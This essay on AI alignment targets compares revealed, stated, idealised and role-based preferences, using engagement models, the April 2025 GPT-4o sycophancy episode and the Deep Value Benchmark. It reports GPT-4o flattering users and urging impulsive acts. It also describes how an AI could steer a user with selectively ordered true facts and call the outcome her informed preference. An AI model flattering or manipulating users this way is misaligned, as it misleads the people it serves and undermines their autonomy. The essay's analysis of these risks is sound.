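A platform designed only to make its users happy could still misread their engagement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, but the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a far-sighted side. Suppose Leah opens a video app. After each video there is a probability $q$ that she would still get something out of another one. There is also a probability $p$ that the video hooks her impulsive side, and then she watches the next one whether or not she has had enough. Videos are worth $\bar v$ each to her on average until she has had enough, and nothing after that. The time each one takes would be worth $W$ to her elsewhere.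 The average number of videos she watches is

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where the first part counts the videos up to the point where she has had enough and the second part counts the extra ones. Her average net gain from the session is

$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Her far-sighted side knows roughly how these sessions go and decides whether to open the app. She stays away if she would lose more than she gains.

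Let $\bar v$ be 2 and $W$ be 1:

| Videos on offer | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Leah's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Videos that are harder still to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The company can count videos but can't see Leah's net gain. In the second and third rows it sees the same increase from five videos to nine, although one change nearly doubled what she gets from the app and the other took most of it away. If the company keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, her sessions will grow to ten videos, where her net gain is zero, and then she will quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, the selection that keeps people watching longest always gives them zero net gain.

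They accept that things with an impulsive appeal can still be good for people. Videos that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, in which case a moderate increase in $p$ can leave Leah better off.

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues count only the far-sighted side's gains as Leah's real gains. They openly say they adopt this point of view, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need. The assumption is reasonable if Leah regrets her long evenings on the app, but less so if she enjoys losing track of time and is glad of it the next day. The far-sighted side also makes choices, since it decides whether she opens the app, so deleting the app reveals a preference at least as clearly as watching a ninth video does.

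### Users approved of the flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

In training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the user ratings give them 4 and 9.

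| Weight on the main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 7 |

Nobody has to prefer flattery for the result to flip. The developer only has to give more weight to a signal that favours it.

Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company followed the users' response and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it had no specific test for sycophancy, which its Model Spec already discouraged.

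Thumbs-up ratings, which are statements of approval, and the trial results, which reflect users' choices to keep using a model, both favoured the worse model here. Volunteers in Cheng and colleagues' experiments similarly preferred the assistant that endorsed whatever they had done. The episode supports Taylor's warning about AI that seeks approval, but it does not support the idea that watching what users do would be safer than listening to what they say. The written principles were the better guide in this case, and they were the signal furthest removed from any individual user.

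Timing probably explains part of the failure. A woman who hears that her business plan is brilliant may click thumbs up, then feel differently a month later when the bank turns her down. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier of the two accounts, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users discover that advice was bad, but it would help less if months of flattery had changed what satisfied them. It is also hard to say how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

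### Forty choices and the wrong lesson

Even a record of careful, consistent choices can mislead an AI. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that she wants family doctors and steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around this kind of coincidence. A model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair but informal. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. If it predicts the first, it has followed the user's deeper value rather than the style.

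The nine models in the test followed the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Showing them 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Instructing them to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33 per cent, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because they then focused on the style. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for today's assistants.

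The user's past choices fit both explanations equally well, and some people do care about the tone of the software they use, so a score of 30 per cent doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70 per cent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and they describe the perfect overlap between value and style as a worst case. The result is better evidence of which explanation these models default to when the choices support both than of their accuracy.

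A statement of the user's values could have settled which option the user would choose. When the researchers told human volunteers which value a user cared about more, the volunteers predicted the user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time. The models also did well in similar checks that told them which values were involved, but they had difficulty working out the value from the choices.

This seems to conflict with the lottery experiment, where choices did better than words. The results probably differ because Ellis and Huang's later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones, so an explanation that fit a person's first choices tended to fit the later ones too, even if it was wrong. The benchmark deliberately breaks that pattern. Past choices are a good guide as long as circumstances stay much the same, but a person's reasons become more useful when circumstances change. An assistant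 that plans Mina's career can't rely on that similarity, because nothing in her record of free evenings resembles a medical degree.

### How far the signals are from the optimisers

None of these signals directly measures the preferences of an optimiser in anyone's brain. Raters' comparisons and written principles mostly come from people other than the user, so they could at best reflect someone else's optimisers. A thumbs-up may come from a drive for praise, a sincere judgement that the answer was good, or simple politeness. The length of Leah's session includes both the videos she wanted and the ones she couldn't stop watching, without showing how much time went to each.

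The lottery choices come closest, because people had money at stake and no audience. Ellis and Huang fitted an expected utility formula to each person's first 13 choices, and it predicted 75 per cent of the later ones, about as many as the AI did. But a rival formula that allows for Allais-type choices gave similar results, so the first formula's success doesn't show that an expected utility maximiser produced the choices.

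Assistants already have to decide what to do when a person's words and choices conflict, and they do it differently. Ellis and Huang found that a person's instructions and past choices led to different predictions about a quarter of the time. In those cases, when given both, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the gap may come from Anthropic's emphasis on written principles and OpenAI's reliance on human raters. That explanation is only a guess, since both companies publish written principles and use human judgements in training. If the difference extends beyond lotteries, Mina's chances of getting the study timetable she asked for may depend partly on which company's assistant she uses.

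## Would better-informed preferences be a better target than either?

Taylor wants AI to serve people's hidden wants, and Millidge thinks it can learn the values they express in language, but these aren't the only possible targets. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six. Applied to Mina's request for help with her evenings, they could produce quite different assistants:

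| Target | What the AI does | What this might mean for Mina |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally tells it to do | It fills every evening with study, including her grandmother's birthday |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | It writes a timetable she could actually keep |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It leaves her evenings free for painting |
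| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It depends on what she would want if she knew more |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It protects her sleep, health and friendships, whatever she asked for |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | It also considers whether it may help her mislead her parents |

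The closest target on the list to Taylor's is revealed preferences, because Gabriel has in mind systems that watch people, work out what they are optimising for and help them achieve it. His main objections to revealed preferences also apply to Taylor's target. People want things that harm them, they want to control other people's private lives, and they learn to want less when they have little hope of more. Reading Mina's wants directly from her brain would avoid errors of inference, but it wouldn't correct these problems in what she wants.

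Gabriel prefers the last target. He thinks an AI should follow principles that let people direct it within limits, such as a ban on harming others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to use. It proposes defining a person's values as the criteria she uses to choose, excluding those that are only means to something else. An assistant could then ask Mina about a choice she was proud of. If she says she gave up a holiday to look after a sick friend because she wanted to be useful, the assistant learns that being useful is one of her criteria, which it could not learn from "medicine" or "painting".

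Informed preferences are the most obvious compromise between stated values and hidden preferences, since both can rest on mistakes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because people can be misinformed.

### Advice from a better-informed self

*Idealised preferences* are what a person would want if she were better informed and reasoned better. An essay co-written by the forum user crazy88 explains why the simplest version of this idea fails. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know, so she would have no wish to look it up. Several philosophers have therefore asked what the informed self would want *for* the actual person.

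*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) calls the actual person A and the idealised one A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's mind, body and circumstances, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve her ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing A+ were about to be in A's position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even knowing how much he would dislike them. Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but wants clear liquids, and recovers. Railton thinks differences like this give us evidence about what is good for people, because acting on wants that match their interests tends to leave them more satisfied.

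The philosopher Michael Smith used a similar idea in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, explains that for Smith, what a person has reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of her would want her actual self to do. Railton's A+ reasons perfectly about means but may keep whatever ultimate ends her psychology gives her. Smith's rational self also revises those ends to fit together better, and he expected all fully rational people to end up agreeing about what to do in any given circumstances.

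If he was right about that, it wouldn't matter whether an AI started from Mina's words or her hidden wants. But nobody has shown that people would agree so completely. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of how reason can criticise ultimate desires and offers another based on what it is to be an agent.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for AI called *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he defined in part as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The AI would work out what people would want after changes like these and act where their wishes agree. He meant this procedure to run once, to choose the goals of a superintelligent AI. Railton was trying to define what is good for a person, so one clear counterexample could refute him, whereas Yudkowsky needs only a method accurate enough to lead to a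 good future.

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might begin. It watches a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. It separates what she ultimately wants from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If she is about to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, the model now predicts that she would choose water.

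The same steps would help the Mina who prefers medicine but applies to art school because she underrates her chances. If the AI replaces her estimate of 0.3 with her real chance of, say, 0.6, the value of applying to medical school rises from 37 to 64, above the 50 for art school. The extrapolated Mina applies to medical school, although what she wants hasn't changed.

This relies on the AI correctly separating Mina's wants from her beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that it can't separate her wants from her errors using her behaviour alone. Yudkowsky agrees that a model good enough to predict a person would be messy, and he expects most of the practical difficulty to be in getting consistent values out of it.

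### Where the idealisation starts

Railton starts from a person's wants, "conscious or unconscious", so hidden ones count from the beginning. Yudkowsky's AI starts from a model of the person's decisions, including decisions about what to say. His definition also brings in endorsed values, because it refers to the people we wish we were. A company in a hurry might use a cheaper method that starts from the user's words, and ask a language model what she would have said if she were better informed.

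| Mina's situation | Starting from what she says at dinner | Starting from what she enjoys and habitually does |
|---|---|---|
| She is lying to her parents | A better plan for getting into medical school | Art school |
| She has misjudged medicine | Probably not medicine, once she knows what ward work is like | Probably not medicine |
| She believes in medicine but paints when tired | Medicine | Painting |

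Idealisation works best for the Mina who has misjudged medicine, because her problem is ignorance. It helps much less with the Mina who is lying. She already knows what doctors do, so if the AI takes "medicine" as her aim, more facts will only help her pursue it more efficiently.

Railton's account avoids this, since A+ would know that Mina wants to paint. But A+ advises Mina for her actual circumstances, which include her parents. A+ might want her to keep saying "medicine" until an art school has offered her a place and a grant. An assistant that followed this advice would help Mina pretend, but the pretence would serve her own purpose.

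For the Mina who believes in medicine, the two starting points lead to different careers. Railton would include both her ambition and her love of painting, along with any desires she has about which should take priority. But she already knows that she paints when she is tired, and further facts may not settle how much weight to give each desire. Gabriel makes Hume's general point that someone who is fully informed and reasons perfectly about means could still have any ends at all.

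### Would there be one informed Mina?

The philosopher David Sobel raised several objections in 1994, which the essay by crazy88 and a co-author applies to Yudkowsky's proposal. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so her many possible informed selves may disagree. An informed Mina at 20 might recommend art school and an informed Mina at 50 might recommend medicine.

Sobel also thought that people can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. So an informed self might need to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She might then see each life very differently from how she saw it at the time, or the process might drive her mad. She might also have become so used to perfection that she thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as someone might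 think about themselves if they had severe brain damage.

The essay responds with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Mina, who start from different times and develop along different paths. Some of these versions vote and bargain over what Mina should do. No version has to live every life, so none needs to lose her memory. But no version can compare all the lives from experience, and detailed simulations might be people to whom we would have obligations.

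The vote also depends on which versions of a person are members, so social pressure can decide the result by shaping those versions. Suppose the AI simulates 100 futures that begin while Mina is still lying, and in 70 of them her parents get their way and she comes to love medicine. If every version gets a seat, medicine wins by 70 votes to 30. If the simulations instead begin just after she has told her parents the truth, the result might be the opposite.

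Yudkowsky answered Sobel's worries about experience with the example of heroin. An addicted version of himself would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat the force of that craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would prefer the AI to judge possible experiences by his current values. This is also the right answer for Ben, who has never tried cocaine. Vivid knowledge of the drug could give an informed Ben a craving that the real Ben is glad not to have. However, this answer makes current values decisive, and we don't know which of Mina's current motives are her values.

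His answer to the objection about death is more convincing. People feel losses roughly two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains, so a perfected self might see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. An AI could correct for this by judging each life on what it contains, without comparing it with the perfected self's life.

### Why listen to her?

Even if all the informed Minas agreed, the real Mina might not care what they thought. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that the philosopher Connie Rosati, in an article published that year, argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Complete information could change Mina's character so much that her informed self's opinion would have no more authority for her than a stranger's.

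One defence comes from a related debate about reasons for action. Tubert argues in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that advice from a more rational version of someone stays closely tied to the actual person's psychology. This helps if the ideal self differs from Mina mainly in reasoning better, but it helps less if the ideal self has absorbed the experience of a thousand lives.

Rosati also objected that such accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals can count among her motives. The idealisation would then include Mina's picture of the doctor she hopes to be as well as her evenings spent painting. That would be fairer to her belief in medicine, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give that picture.

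*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) argues that Railton's account either lacks authority or is circular. If A+ just happens to want something for Mina, it is unclear why that should have authority over her. If A+ has authority because she can recognise what is good for Mina, the account assumes what it was meant to explain. An AI developer could accept this objection and still use A+'s advice, since advice can be useful without defining what is good. But the developer would then need some other reason to let the advice overrule Mina.

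The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how to choose a procedure for idealising someone's values in *On the limits of idealized values*. The procedure could give her all the relevant facts, let her imagine them vividly, remove her biases, or have representatives of different perspectives argue and vote. These procedures may give different results, and choosing between them involves a judgement about what matters, which Carlsmith says is ultimately up to the reader. A designer who wants to remove Mina's biases, for example, has to decide whether her special concern for her parents is one.

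One reply is to run several procedures and rely on them only where they agree. Under nearly all of them, Lonnie would not drink milk, and the Mina who has misjudged medicine would probably visit a hospital before applying. Disagreement among the procedures would be a good reason to let her decide.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences, including informed ones, as the general target for alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of people's preferences leaves out much of what they care about. They also think some values can't be put on a single scale.

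Suppose Mina can't say that either career would be better for her. If the two were exactly equal in value, an extra £100 from the art school should make her prefer it. If she is just as torn after the offer, no pair of numbers describes her attitude. An AI that had recorded her as indifferent would choose art school for her because of the £100.

Expected utility theory also gives no standard for which preferences are acceptable. It requires only that they be consistent, and cruel preferences can be consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still let AI learn a reward function for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade everything off on one scale. They propose that other systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate and agree on its standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would try to act as a good assistant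 should.

An exam-planning app and a careers service could then treat Mina differently without having to discover her true self. The app would write the timetable and tell her honestly whether she could keep to it. The careers service would ask why she wants to be a doctor and whether she has seen what the work involves. Both might have a rule against showing her parents what she says in confidence. These standards are useful for every version of Mina because neither service has to work out which version is using it.

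But people could face social pressure during the negotiation. Mina's parents have a stake in an assistant they pay for, and they may want to read her messages. A public meeting about how AI should treat religion or sex may also produce rules that few attendees privately support.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) supports the role-based approach with an example from hospitals. Nurses may focus on a patient's care as a whole and doctors on diagnosis and treatment, so an average of their preferences could suit neither profession. Li also describes a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose rules for AI differed from the developers' own. This is a good reason to include such groups, but Li warns that including them gives them the work of explaining their values, and that groups with fewer resources to organise may get worse results.

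A related proposal from 2025, which Li discusses, is to give AI "thick" values that come with a description and a justification. A thin record might show only that Mina chose medicine, while a thick one might add that she wants work in which people depend on her, and why. Thin values can more easily be the product of addiction, manipulation or unequal power, because they come without reasons that anyone could examine. Mina's explanation would help an assistant notice that she has never seen a hospital ward. It would help less if she were lying, since people who falsify their preferences usually learn to give reasons for them too.

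### When the assistant changes the person

All of these targets are harder to define if the AI affects what people want. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this influence is normal and unavoidable. People's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and more abstract values all change, partly through the tools they use. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to news feeds altered the emotions people expressed. The effect was tiny, and expressing an emotion isn't the same as wanting something, but the experiment shows that a ranking system can influence people without giving them arguments.

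Their proposal is to improve people's lives as far as the AI can judge, subject to five limits:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's different kinds of preference.
- She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back.
- It shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

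To apply the limit on influence, the AI compares her expected preferences at time $t$ with what they would have been under some baseline. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the two, the rule is

$$\Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

Suppose we could measure Mina's interest in medicine on a scale from 0 to 100, and it would stay at 50 without the assistant. With the assistant, it rises to 52, 55, 59 and 64 over four weeks, so the gaps are 2, 5, 9 and 14. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 10 and $B$ is 25, the assistant stays within both limits for three weeks and exceeds both in the fourth.

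Without the limit, a successful manipulator could pass the test of looking back. If an assistant flattered Mina into loving medicine, she might be delighted with the result. But the limit depends on the baseline. If her parents would have talked her into medicine anyway, an assistant that tells her about art schools moves her away from the baseline, which counts as influence under the rule. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of non-intervention doesn't work when a person's current path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They suggest other baselines, such as what a human tutor would do, and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits.

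A stricter rule they discuss would allow an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes and very little else does. Mina would be safe from manipulation but wouldn't get any help.

### Pressure, manipulation and the right to object

| Target | Does it resist social pressure? | Does it resist manipulation by the AI? | Can the person contest the result? |
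|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values | Only if she can speak safely | Poorly, since the AI can talk her round | Yes, by saying something else |
| Internal preferences | Better than public statements, though upbringing shapes them | Poorly over time, since the AI can change wants too | Hardly, because her objection is only more evidence |
| Idealised preferences | It depends on the starting point | It depends on who chooses the information | Only by disputing the facts or the procedure |
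| Objective interests | Fairly well, unless pressure shaped the list of interests | Fairly well, since persuasion can't make her healthy | Only by disputing the list or how it applies to her |
| Role-based standards | It depends on how people agreed on them | Well, if they forbid it and someone checks | Yes, by appealing to the standard |
| Limits on influence | Poorly, if the baseline includes the pressure | Well, if anyone can measure it | Partly, by disputing the measurements |

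Idealised preferences are more open to manipulation than they seem. Railton suggests that we might get from A to the better-informed A+ through a series of small changes in belief, but only if their order doesn't matter in the end, which he calls a big "if". If it does matter, an AI steering Mina towards becoming a doctor could tell her about grateful patients first and night shifts last. It could do this using only true facts, then describe the result as her informed preference.

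Mina would also find it hard to object to an AI that acted on her idealised preferences. If she says she doesn't want what her informed self would want, the AI can answer that she doesn't know enough yet. Berlin had the same worry about rulers who claim to speak for their subjects' "real" selves. It is safer for the AI to offer idealised preferences as advice, with its reasons, because Mina can then check the facts and reject the conclusion.

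Role-based standards do better here because the user can know them. If the assistant shows her parents her messages, she can point to the rule against it without having to prove anything about her inner life. But a rule like "help users achieve their aims" doesn't specify her aims, so the assistant still has to ask her and look for signs that she can't answer freely.

### When people want to hurt others

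Neither stated values nor internal preferences contain a limit on harming other people, and more information doesn't necessarily add one. Railton admits that some people might be made in such a way that unpleasant things really are good for them. He would rather call a cruel desire immoral than deny that satisfying it could benefit the person who has it. An AI that served one person's good, as Railton defines it, would therefore need a separate rule to protect everyone else. Smith hoped that all rational people would agree, and his account would rule out cruelty if they agreed to reject it.

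Yudkowsky's procedure offers more protection because it relies on wishes that people share, and a sadist's victims don't share his. It gives much less protection to those whose wishes it leaves out. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes favoured farming animals in painful conditions, the animals' own wishes would not be counted against it.

Gabriel says that serving people's objective interests is safer, at least when the AI considers everyone's interests. But stealing can be in a person's interest, and it might be in a society's interest to punish an innocent man if that prevents a riot. This is partly why he wants principles that include rights and fairness. Kanwal and Tran's five limits mainly protect the user, so the AI could respect all of them while a user became steadily more cruel, if he was already heading that way and never regretted it.

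Role-based standards can rule out harm directly. Suppose a man asks an assistant to find out where his former wife lives, after she has moved to get away from him. The assistant can refuse because no good assistant would help with that, without first working out whether he really wants to find her.
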